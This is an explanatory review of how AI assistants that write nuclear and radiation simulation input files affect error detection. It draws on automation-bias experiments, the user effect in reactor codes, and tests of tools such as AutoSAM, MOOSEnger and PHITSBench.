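# Checking AI-written simulation input files: do AI assistants help or hinder engineers in finding errors?

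## How engineers write and check simulation input files

Engineers use computer simulation to assess safety when they cannot simply run a test, for example to predict how a reactor core cools after a pipe breaks, how much radiation gets through a shield, or how much dose a radiotherapy beam delivers to a tumour and the surrounding tissue. The simulation program, which engineers call a code, contains general physics and numerical methods. The details of the particular reactor, shield or patient come from an input file, a text file that specifies the geometry, materials, conditions and options for one problem. Many engineers still call it an "input deck", a term from the days of punched cards. The analyst is the engineer who prepares the simulation, runs it and is responsible for the result. Until recently, the analyst also wrote the input file, often by adapting an older one.

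AI assistants now write these files from descriptions in ordinary language, leaving analysts to review them. Some people expect analysts to check AI-written files too loosely. Others expect the assistant to make so few errors that looser checking does little harm. Still others think the checking procedure matters more than who or what wrote the file. Hardly anyone has directly measured how AI assistants affect errors in simulation input files. The closest experiments come from radiotherapy planning and programming.

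### What an input file contains

MCNP, a code from Los Alamos National Laboratory, follows neutrons, photons and other particles through matter one at a time. *MCNP User's Manual* (Werner, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes an input file as three blocks separated by blank lines: cells (regions of space, each with a material and a density), the surfaces that bound the cells, and data such as the particle source, the make-up of the materials and the quantities to calculate. The short but complete file below describes a ball of water 5 cm in radius with a neutron source at its centre, and it contains one error.

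```
Neutron source in a ball of water
1  1  1.0  -1  IMP:N=1    $ cell 1: material 1, inside surface 1
2  0        1  IMP:N=0    $ cell 2: empty, outside surface 1

1  SO  5                  $ surface 1: sphere, radius 5 cm

SDEF                      $ source, all settings at default
M1  1001 2  8016 1        $ material 1: two hydrogen, one oxygen
F2:N  1                   $ result wanted: flux across surface 1
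NPS  100000               $ follow 100,000 neutrons
```

The error is the density of the water, the entry 1.0 in the line for cell 1. In MCNP a negative density means grams per cubic centimetre. A positive one means atoms per barn-centimetre, a barn-centimetre being a volume of 10⁻²⁴ cm³. The analyst meant 1 g/cm³ and should have typed -1.0. Water at that density has

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6022}{18.015} \times 3 \approx 0.100 \text{ atoms per barn-centimetre,}$$

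where 0.6022 is Avogadro's number in units of 10²⁴, 18.015 is the mass of a mole of water in grams, and 3 is the number of atoms in a molecule. So the water in this file is ten times too dense. Neutrons meet as much matter in 5 cm as they would in half a metre of real water, and the calculated flux at the surface comes out too low. In a shielding calculation that is the dangerous direction, since a thin shield will look adequate. The size of the mistake also depends on the material: the same slip with iron at 7.86 g/cm³ gives a density about 93 times too high.

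MCNP accepts either sign for a density, so a simulation with the wrong sign still runs and produces a flux. This is a silent error, meaning one that doesn't stop the simulation and gives a plausible result. MCNP makes over 800 checks of the input and stops when an entry breaks a basic rule of the format, but a density of 1.0 breaks no rule. Werner and colleagues warn that the checking "is not foolproof". They recommend also testing the geometry by removing all materials and flooding the model with particles, so that gaps and overlaps between cells show up as lost particles. That test cannot find a wrong density because it removes the materials.

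An analyst can also make a silent error by leaving something out. The bare SDEF line above gives neutrons of 14 MeV by default, so an analyst who wanted a different energy but forgot to enter it gets an ordinary run at 14 MeV. If a list of cell parameters has the wrong length, MCNP in some cases only prints a warning, sets the values to zero and carries on. Even the manual contains a silent error. In its sample problem, the centre of a small iron sphere is at z = 4 in the list of surfaces but at z = 4.5 in the complete file a few pages later. Both entries are valid, so a reader needs the drawing of the problem to tell which is right.

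### From drawings to numbers

The input file for a reactor accident simulation is far longer, and the analyst can copy few of its entries straight from a drawing. Codes such as RELAP5 calculate the flow of water and steam through a network of mostly one-dimensional volumes. The analyst has to devise this network, called a nodalization, by dividing the vessel, pipes and pumps into volumes and working out the length, flow area, elevation and flow resistance of each.

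The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) describes how careful organisations turn source documents into an input file. The analyst collects the as-built drawings and material data and derives each number on a calculation sheet. Where two references disagree, the analyst picks one and writes down why. After an independent engineer has checked the sheets, the numbers are written in the code's syntax, and that step is documented and checked separately. The sheets let a reviewer trace any figure in the model back to its source. If an AI assistant goes straight from a description to finished syntax, the reviewer has no calculation sheets unless somebody asks for them.

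The finished model then has to behave like the plant. In a study of how the code user and boundary conditions affect RELAP calculations of a research reactor, Khedr, Adorni and D'Auria (2005) give three conditions for accepting a model: its geometry matches the real system, it reproduces the measured steady state of normal operation, and it performs satisfactorily when conditions change with time. A model that passes for one kind of accident may need changes and new tests for another. The steady-state test is good at exposing errors such as a badly wrong flow resistance in the main cooling loop, but it will not expose a wrong opening pressure for a relief valve that stays shut in normal operation.

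### Three questions about a result

A wrong simulation result may come from the input file, the numerical solution or the physics, and engineers need to ask a different question to check each one.

- *Does the file match the problem the analyst meant to solve?* With the missing minus sign it does not. MCNP correctly solves a problem about impossibly dense water.
- *Does the code solve its equations correctly?* Round-off, time steps that are too long and differences between compilers belong here.
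- *Are they the right equations?* Reactor codes rely on formulas that researchers fitted to experiments, for instance for the drag between steam and water among fuel rods. Outside the range of those experiments the formulas may fail.

Developers can do much of the work on the numerics and the physics once for many analysts, by comparing the code with experiments. Analysts must check that each new input file matches the problem, and this is where an AI assistant makes the most direct difference. The two kinds of checking overlap because the analyst sets the time step and the nodalization in the file, and both affect how accurately the code solves its equations.

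Structural engineering divides errors in a similar way. In *Quick Methods*, Hanson (2006) separates human error from errors due to idealisation of the structure, assumptions in the method, and round-off. He argues that the load and strength factors in design standards cover most of the error from the other three sources but make no allowance for human error. For example, a safety margin sized for variation in material strength offers little protection against a density that is wrong by a factor of ten.

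### The user effect

Nuclear engineers had evidence of how much simulation results depend on the analyst decades before AI assistants. Most of it comes from international standard problems (ISPs), exercises in which organisations model the same experiment and compare their calculations with the measurements. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's overview (2000) covers ISP-1 to ISP-43. Many participants used the same version of the same code and still got different answers. D'Auria (1990) named this the "user effect" in *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions*.

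The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency defines user effects as any differences between calculations that use the same code version and specifications for a given plant or facility. It reports that results in several standard problems varied widely whichever code the participants used, and it lists eight main sources of user effects.

| Source | What the analyst has to settle |
|---|---|
| Nodalization | How to divide a three-dimensional plant into mostly one-dimensional volumes |
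| Code options and model parameters | Which physical models to use; uncertain values such as pressure loss coefficients |
| System characteristics | Small bypass flows; where the system loses heat |
| Components | Behaviour of pumps, valves and separators, sometimes by extrapolation from smaller devices |
| Initial and boundary conditions | Whether the model has reached a stable steady state before the accident starts |
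| State and transport properties | Entries for property tables, such as those for the gaps in fuel rods |
| Time steps | Whether to override the automatic control |
| Input errors | Wrong values that get past the automatic consistency checks |

Only the last row is about plain mistakes. Most of the others involve judgements on which competent analysts can differ. The agency is inconsistent about whether plain mistakes are part of the user effect, since its introduction lists undiscovered mistakes in the input deck as a separate cause of discrepancy. An AI assistant's file can differ from an expert's without either being wrong, so a test score that counts every difference as an error will partly measure the user effect.

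These choices can still decide the answer to a safety question. Khedr and colleagues took an existing RELAP5 model of a 1 MW pool-type research reactor, added air space above the pool water, raised the resistance to reverse flow in one valve and shortened the maximum time step. They then simulated a pump failure in both models with the reactor still at full power. In both, natural circulation took over and rose to about 17 kg/s, and the water in the core began to boil after more than four hours. The circulation then stopped in the original model, but in the modified one it rose to 55.5 kg/s and the fuel cladding cooled to below the local boiling point. Their explanation is that the original model had no room for the water to expand, so pressure swings threw a large amount of it out. That is a good physical argument for the modified model, but they had no measurements of the accident to check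 it against, and a lack of data kept them from completing the acceptance tests.

According to Shotkin (1997), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had moved to more physically based codes almost twenty years earlier, partly to give analysts fewer choices in the input deck, but a considerable user effect remained. Aksan (1993), in *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations*, cautions that some of what people attribute to the user has other causes. The agency mostly recommends organisational remedies, such as training, documentation and independent review.

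### How practising engineers find errors

Hanson's *Blinded by the Byte* reports interviews with 35 structural engineers, who described 71 specific errors and how each was found. These interviews are the best source on how individual engineers notice errors, since comparisons between organisations show only how much results differ. Nearly one-fifth of the errors were found in the field, where finding them is most expensive. Engineers found two-fifths by using skills they had been taught.

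*A Procedure for Gathering Experience from Practicing Engineers in order to Teach it to Students* (Hanson and Brophy, 2006) describes interviews in which each engineer was asked about the most recent time they had discovered something unreasonable in a result, then about the most alarming time, and what had caught their attention. Of the 87 cases and general examples in an early tally, 23 involved comparison (a hand calculation against the computer, or one program against another), 22 previous experience, 14 discovery in the field, 7 rules of thumb and 5 tracing how loads travel to the foundation. *Preliminary Results from Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Results* (Hanson and Brophy, 2009) reports a later tally of 106, in which comparison was again the most common method, with 34.

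Most of these strategies check the results, not the input. One of the ten quick checks that Hanson drew from the interviews is to add up the vertical reactions in the model and see whether the building weighs what the engineer expects. The same check works on the ball of water. A sphere of 5 cm radius should contain about 0.52 kg, but with the missing minus sign it contains 5.2 kg. An analyst who worked out the mass beforehand would catch the error without knowing the sign rule.

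*How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2020) concludes that designers should share responsibility for quality control with reviewers. Of the 67 specific errors in an early count, engineers had found 28 in their own work, and the other 39 involved a second person. Hanson takes this as support for having a second person check the work, but acknowledges that his interviewees were mostly experienced people who spend much of their time reviewing, and that people don't like to talk about their own mistakes.

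The interviews can't be used to calculate a detection rate (the share of existing errors that a check finds), because nobody knows how many errors these engineers missed. A small side trial suggests they missed some. Four of the engineers each spent about 20 hours on a trial design before the interview. When asked how they had reviewed it for errors, they either struggled to answer or admitted that they hadn't, and the interviewer found several errors while going through the designs with them.

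Hanson often hears practitioners complain that "junior engineers trust the computer too much". Research on automation has more exact terms for this. *Automation complacency* is watching or checking a machine's work less closely than needed because it is usually right. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. An *omission error* is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as when a reviewer accepts the density of 1.0 because the assistant raised no concern. A *commission error* is following incorrect machine output, as when an analyst changes a correct -1.0 to 1.0 on the assistant's advice.

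### Errors written and errors left

Complacency lowers the detection rate. What matters for safety is the number of errors still in the file after checking:

$$\text{remaining errors} = \text{errors written} \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

Suppose an analyst writes a file with ten errors and a reviewer finds 67% of them, leaving 3.3 on average. If an assistant writes the same file with only five errors, the reviewer has to find more than 34% of them, about half the earlier rate, to leave fewer than 3.3. Evidence that reviewers find a smaller share of the errors in AI-written files therefore does not establish that those files end up worse. The 67% is illustrative, and measured detection rates vary a good deal from task to task.

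The formula is crude because it counts a misplaced decimal in a minor heat loss the same as a tenfold error in density, and it ignores errors that a reviewer adds by changing a correct line. It also treats the detection rate as a property of the reviewer, although the rate depends just as much on which errors are in the file. Suppose five of the analyst's ten errors are obvious and five are silent, and the reviewer catches all of the obvious ones and 34% of the silent ones, which gives the overall rate of 67%. If the assistant avoids the five obvious errors but makes the five silent ones, the detection rate drops to 34% even though the reviewer checks just as carefully. After review, 3.3 errors remain, the same number as in the analyst's file.

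## The view that AI assistance weakens error detection

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, gives good reason to expect that engineers will catch a smaller share of errors when an AI assistant writes the input file. Since the early 1990s, researchers have run experiments, many with flight simulations, in which people had to catch the occasional failures of a machine that usually worked. Participants often missed events that people working without the machine noticed. It makes sense to watch a reliable machine less closely than an unreliable one, and people start doing so without deciding to, so the researchers don't attribute the missed events to laziness.

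### How attention moves away from a reliable machine

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation complacency and automation bias, which earlier researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, and explains both in terms of attention. To apply this to input files, suppose the first dozen files from an assistant turn out to be correct. The analyst now expects the next one to be correct too, and uses checking time for other work. The analyst used to trace 200 of a file's 400 entries back to the drawings and data sheets, but now traces 40. If the thirteenth file contains one wrong entry, equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that the analyst traces it has dropped from 50% to 10%.

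According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and teams as well as individuals.

Silent errors could make this worse, because analysts who miss them will underestimate how often the assistant fails. If each file contains one silent error on average and the analyst traces a fifth of the entries, the analyst will find about one error in every five files and may well conclude that the other four were clean. That would seem to justify tracing even fewer entries next time. This feedback loop is inferred from the attention account, and nobody seems to have measured it with input files.

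*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes a broader argument, based on process plants and aircraft. Companies automate a control task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when the computer weighs more variables than a person could, and does so faster and by more exact criteria.

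Part of Bainbridge's argument depends on speed, since a control-room operator has to judge the process while it is running, whereas an analyst can take a week to check an input file. Her points about skill apply better to checking input files. People retain knowledge by using it, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. A junior analyst who has never divided a reactor into volumes will likewise struggle to judge an assistant's nodalization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, cites similar evidence from a clinical study. Three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

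Bainbridge also argued that if people have to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make those decisions by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. An assistant that produces a finished file with no calculation sheets does not meet this requirement.

### What happened in the flight simulations

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated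 between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

Parasuraman and colleagues compared steady reliability with fluctuating reliability, and some of the steady routines had consistently low reliability. The result may therefore have as much to do with predictability as with quality. The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and participants then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A reviewer who sets aside an afternoon for one input file may therefore do much better than one who is also running three other simulations.

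*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separated omission errors from ordinary lapses of attention. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

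Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Some general scepticism about a machine evidently does not stop people from following it when it is wrong.

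The same students did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. They got about eleven more events right because of correct prompts and about six more wrong because of faulty ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people become worse at catching a machine's failures, but not that they would be better off without the machine.

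It also fits the attention account only in part. If the aid had freed attention for other tasks, the students who had it should have tracked the moving target more closely, but they did not. They may have relied on the aid to monitor the gauges and map, since students who thought it was taking responsibility for those tasks made more errors of both kinds.

Having a second person check may not solve the problem for engineers. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, pairs of students were as likely as students working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. The experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped to watch for events and worked through multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed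 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

This result is less discouraging for engineering review than it seems, because both members of a pair watched the same screen at the same time with the same aid, and one of them also had to do arithmetic. A colleague who checks an input file a week later, with the drawings at hand, works under different conditions.

Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the on-screen instructions. Explaining automation bias and the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not affect omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is consistent with this result if "prevent" means "eliminate". A person who has been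 warned about automation bias can check a wrong instruction, but has no cue to look for an event that the aid has not announced. Most silent errors in an AI-written input file are of this second kind.

### When prescribing alerts fail

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied the question outside the cockpit, in a task that involves checking written entries against a reference. They asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine invented patients, using a simulated computer system. For each patient, the students received a short history and a list of medicines to enter, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

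Every student worked under three conditions. In some scenarios the system gave no alerts, and the students knew it. In others it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the rest it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and they were told that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check them against the reference.

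| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the student missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Scenarios in which the student left out the safe medicine used for comparison | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Prescribing errors of all kinds | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts cut total errors by 59%, and faulty alerts raised them by 87%. Given these figures, the alerts would have to be right in about 60% of scenarios for students to make fewer errors with them than without them. That calculation assumes that people rely on alerts to the same degree however accurate they are, which contradicts the attention account. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making people even less able to catch its failures.

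Every faulty scenario combined a missing alert with a false one, so the experiment can't show how many students missed the dangerous medicine because the system didn't flag it, and how many because they had dealt with the false alert and thought they were done.

Neither complexity nor interruptions changed the result. Lyell and colleagues made some scenarios more complex, with 17 pieces of information and eight medicines instead of six and three, and interrupted others with a dose calculation. With faulty alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of simple scenarios, 75.0% of complex ones and 79.3% of interrupted ones. But the extra complexity hardly affected students without alerts either, and Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex scenarios were not hard enough to show an effect. Half-finished orders also stayed on the screen during interruptions, so students could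 easily resume them. Research on time pressure has produced mixed results, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology.

In this experiment, the students wrote the prescriptions and the machine checked them. An analyst who writes an input file by hand and asks an assistant to check it is in much the same position, but the roles are reversed when the analyst reviews a file that the assistant wrote.

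### Is writing the file a check in itself?

One argument for this view is that writing an input file exposes errors that reviewing it may not. To enter a relief valve's opening pressure, an analyst has to find the valve's data sheet, and may then notice that the sheet describes a valve the plant replaced years ago or that the drawing gives a different pressure. This check is unplanned and happens because the analyst can't fill in the entry without reading the document. When an assistant fills in the entry, the reviewer sees a plausible pressure and can accept it without opening the data sheet. If the argument is right, a reviewer could be as attentive as an analyst writing the file and still find fewer errors.

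Phoenix makes the same case for software in *Retrieval Beats Reading for Comprehension Debt*. Programmers used to come to understand their programs by writing them, because they had to decide every branch and name every variable. Phoenix draws on experience as a developer and offers no measurements.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Bainbridge wrote that operators who follow advice act more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than operators who work out the sequence of actions themselves. An experienced operator remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the plant. This knowledge takes time to build up, and someone who has only read the displays doesn't have it. Psychologists have also found a "generation effect", meaning that people tend to remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. But the effect has limits. Karpicke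 and Zaromb (2010), quoted in Matuschak's *Generation effect*, note that people often recall lists they have read just as well as lists they have generated, and sometimes better. Remembering a word list is also very different from noticing an inconsistency between two drawings.

Research on AI assistance is a little more relevant. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use security-scanning tools, cites a finding from knowledge work that people given fluent AI assistance felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. It also cites evidence that people rely less blindly on an AI recommendation if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. An analyst who writes an input file makes that kind of decision for every entry they work out from the sources.

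Some evidence, however, suggests that people can miss errors in what they enter themselves. Plants have long made operators keep a log so that they pay attention to a steady process, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The medical students entered every order themselves, and without alerts they still missed almost half of the dangerous medicines, though they were copying a list that someone else had drawn up. If authorship protects against errors, the protection must come from working out the entries rather than typing them, and analysts who adapt an older file skip much of that work. Authors also can't see their own misunderstandings. Someone who believes that a positive density in MCNP means grams per cubic centimetre will type 1.0 and find nothing wrong on rereading it. In Hanson's interviews, too, finding an error often involved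 a second person.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could insert a contradiction into a set of plant documents, ask some analysts to write the input file and others to review an AI-written one, and count how many in each group notice it. Nobody seems to have done this. For now, the argument is most convincing for faults in the source documents, such as an outdated data sheet, and least convincing for formatting errors, where the writer has no obvious advantage over a careful reader.

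### Do experts do better at their own work?

The main objection to this evidence is that the experiments tested the wrong people. Students in a flight simulation have nothing at stake, and they know less about flying than an analyst knows about reactors. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked at why some studies of AI advice find automation bias and others don't. Several of the studies that found it asked paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, to judge matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave people with relevant training a task unlike their normal work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when domain experts did realistic tasks, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

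According to the survey, most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is hard and which nobody can check on the spot. Engineers have an advantage here because they can look up values such as the density of water.

The objection is serious, but it rests on few studies, and the survey's count is inconsistent. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies with bias but divide them into groups of five, two and three, which makes ten. They also compare across studies in which expertise, motivation and task difficulty all vary together. Bias can also weaken without disappearing. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias among experts, and Skitka mentions a parallel experiment with pilots in which the bias persisted in two-person crews. Ziadeh and Knoche report that searching through long texts or images tires people, who then tend to look only at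 what the AI has highlighted. The same could happen with a reactor input file, which is very long. Experiments in which radiotherapy staff or programmers check machine-made work are closer to the analyst's situation than most of those in the survey.

The experiments may also understate the problem, because their machines failed often. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events out of 100, and the prescribing alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. A good AI assistant might make a serious error in only one file out of fifty. If people check less when they expect fewer errors, an experienced analyst will check least when the assistant is this reliable.

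High stakes don't reliably keep people alert either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People who trusted the system chose to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen money, despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong. This single case doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it involved people doing their real jobs.

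*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that people tend to rely on an automated aid less than its reliability warrants. In an earlier ship-navigation experiment by Wickens and colleagues, the aid was right 87% of the time, but participants followed it only 71% of the time. When they followed it, they kept more than twice as far from the other ship as when they didn't. So it is too simple to say that people trust machines too much. Relying on an aid too little doesn't ensure that people catch its errors, however, because someone can reject good advice on one occasion and accept bad advice on the next. In their own two experiments, Pharmer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much people said they trusted the aid and how often they followed it. Telling analysts to be more suspicious of AI-written files is therefore unlikely to change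 their checking very much.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as persisting with newer AI tools, citing evidence from medical diagnosis and other assisted decisions. It adds that the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An analyst who signs a safety calculation is far more accountable than those participants, but correcting a nodalization also takes far more effort than correcting an annotation.

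## The view that AI assistance leaves fewer errors

Engineers who build AI assistants for simulation codes care more about how many errors a file starts with than about how well people check it. Their argument, pieced together from several projects, has three parts. An assistant copies the four-hundredth value as accurately as the first and applies one convention throughout. It can also run the simulation and repair the file before a person sees it. The analyst can then spend the hours saved on judging the physics.

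The harm from careless checking is limited, which supports this view, because at worst reviewers find none of the assistant's errors. If reviewers find the illustrative 67% of the errors in an analyst's file, an assistant that writes fewer than a third as many errors would leave fewer in the file even if nobody reviewed it. If reviewers used to find 90% of the errors, the assistant might have to write fewer than a tenth as many.

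### Copying, repairing and saving time

Much of the work of preparing an input file is copying. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts collect design data from diagrams, reports and databases, reconcile it and type it into the code's syntax, which can take days to weeks for a single model. Analysts can make a mistake each time they transfer data. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for MELCOR No-Coding* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the "user effect" as the reason for automating input files for MELCOR, a code for severe reactor accidents. The paper uses the term to mean missing lines, wrong values and inconsistent numbering. These are plain mistakes, and only a small part of what the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency includes in the term.

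Consistent errors could also be easier to find. An analyst who knows MCNP's sign rule may still forget one minus sign among fifty densities. An assistant working from the wrong rule is more likely to get all fifty wrong, and a reviewer who spots one will then check the rest. Commercial developers are also working on MCNP syntax. *MCNP Criticality Calculation Support using Cyclone Sage AI Assistant* (Cork and Page, 2025) presents an assistant for MCNP criticality calculations, which check whether fissile material could sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society lists an earlier talk on the same software whose title gives the aim as "Simplified MCNP Syntax Generation".

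Users can also correct an assistant once and have the correction apply to every later file. *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI resources that have come with PHITS, a Japanese radiation transport code, since September 2026. When an assistant makes a mistake, the user can add a caution to a text file that the assistant must consult on later jobs.

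The second part of the argument, running and repairing, deals with errors that make the code stop. The assistant receives the error message, changes the file and tries again, so the reviewer never has to deal with those errors. The rules supplied with PHITS also require the assistant to run a geometry check after changing the geometry, and to confirm that no regions overlap or are undefined before it starts the real calculation. According to *Automating Monte Carlo simulations in nuclear engineering*, an assistant for the FLUKA radiation code resolved questions about error messages in under a minute, whereas users of the code's online forum often waited days.

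Abulawi and colleagues expect experienced analysts to spend the time saved on improving model fidelity, choosing scenarios and interpreting results. Yang Liu, one of AutoSAM's developers, told Texas A&M Engineering that a related tool for searching nuclear documents does the reading and retrieval, "and you just need to verify". The word "just" is optimistic, because people in the flight and prescribing experiments verified machine output badly. The developers' best reply is that an analyst who hasn't spent two weeks typing has more time and energy to verify. That is plausible, although Skitka's students did no better at their other task when they had an automated aid.

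### How AutoSAM turns documents into an input file

AutoSAM works in five steps to write input files for the System Analysis Module (SAM), an Argonne National Laboratory code that calculates coolant flow and heat transfer in advanced reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses SAM in licensing. SAM is closed-source, so little of its syntax appears in language models' training data, and AutoSAM's developers had to supply it.

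1. *Retrieval from the manuals.* The language model always has a short set of instructions on how a SAM file is laid out, with a few examples. A searchable store holds the full user guide and theory manual in short passages, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes up, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model.
2. *Extraction from tables and drawings.* Spreadsheets go to the model whole. For PDFs, a program called Nougat turns images of the pages into text, tables and equations. Nougat can't interpret figures, so a second model describes each drawing and plot. From a diagram of a coolant loop, AutoSAM lists the labelled points and their coordinates, then works out where each pipe starts, which way it runs, how long it is and what it connects to.
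3. *Review.* AutoSAM puts the extracted values into a structured text file that people can read easily, along with references to the sources. It points out missing data and labels the values it has assumed. The analyst can correct or add to this file before approving it.
4. *Generation.* The language model combines the approved file with any spreadsheets the analyst has supplied and writes the input file in SAM's syntax, with comments.
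5. *Validation.* A checking tool looks for missing blocks and syntax errors. It can also check units, the connections between components, and the initial and boundary conditions.

The analyst then runs SAM. In the published tests, the user ran it by hand and passed any error messages back to AutoSAM, so the tests don't show how well automatic running and repair work. The developers have since been working on automating this part.

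The review file addresses one objection to AI-written files. It partly serves the same purpose as the calculation sheets that careful organisations keep, because a reviewer can trace a pipe length to the page it came from. It also comes closer to meeting Bainbridge's requirement that people be able to follow how a machine reached its decisions.

But some entries in the input file may first appear after the analyst has approved the review file. In step 4, the language model is prompted to fill in any missing blocks, functions, boundary conditions and solver settings using "engineering best practices". One solver setting is the time step, and changing it was one of the three changes that together altered the outcome of the accident in Khedr's research reactor. A careful analyst would therefore also have to compare the finished input file with the review file.

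### What the AutoSAM tests found

Abulawi and colleagues tried the system on four problems that it had not seen before.

The first problem was a vertical pipe one metre long, carrying liquid sodium and losing no heat. AutoSAM received all the data in a spreadsheet. In the simulation, the sodium correctly left the pipe at the same temperature at which it entered. The second problem was a coolant channel surrounded by fuel and cladding. The inlet temperature rose by 100 K over ten seconds, and the simulation correctly showed the fuel warming and the reactivity falling smoothly. AutoSAM used all 30 values supplied for the first problem and all 49 for the second.

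In the other two problems, AutoSAM had to find much of the data in documents. One was a simplified core of the sodium-cooled Advanced Burner Test Reactor, with 250 MW of heat divided among five parallel channels. The other was the main coolant loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, including its core, pump and heat exchanger. AutoSAM extracted 45 of the 51 items it needed from the PDFs and all 37 from the drawings. For the molten salt loop, the user also supplied a spreadsheet of component dimensions and pump data that were missing or unclear in the documents. Both models ran and behaved broadly as expected. In the molten salt loop, for example, the salt heated in the core and cooled in the heat exchanger.

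These results are good evidence that an assistant can assemble a working model from mixed documents, but weaker evidence that every number in the model is right. Abulawi and colleagues mostly compared the simulation results with the trends they expected, and a file with wrong values can produce the right trend. In the first problem, for example, a pipe of the wrong length or diameter would also have had the same temperature at both ends. Abulawi and colleagues also caution that the extraction counts describe how information moves through the system and are not a formal measure of quality.

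In the burner reactor test, the user noticed that the system pressure was too high. AutoSAM traced the problem to a wrong value for the pressure loss in the flow path, recommended a correction and updated the file. This is the division of labour that the builders have in mind, with the user noticing that the physics looks wrong and AutoSAM searching for the cause. It only works if the wrong value has a visible effect and the user knows roughly what pressure to expect.

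### How assistants for other codes performed

Work on MOOSE, a simulation framework from Idaho National Laboratory, shows the effect of running and repairing input files most clearly. In *MOOSEnger*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) gave language models 200 problem descriptions. On its own, GPT 5.2 wrote 10 input files that ran. With MOOSEnger, which supplies documentation, checks the file, runs it and has the model repair it, GPT 5.2 wrote 179. An open model, Gemma 4 31B, went from none to 153.

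A file that runs can still be wrong, so Li and colleagues added ten problems with known answers. They used the method of manufactured solutions, which means choosing the answer first and then working out the source or load that would produce it. All ten files described the intended problem, and eight ran and met the accuracy requirement.

*PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 282 tasks for PHITS. A task counted as solved only if the file ran and its results closely matched those of a reference file. The table shows how many tasks the model solved.

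| What the model had | Changing a working file (65 tasks) | Repairing a broken file (131 tasks) | Writing a file from a description (86 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about PHITS | 62 | 92 | 0 |
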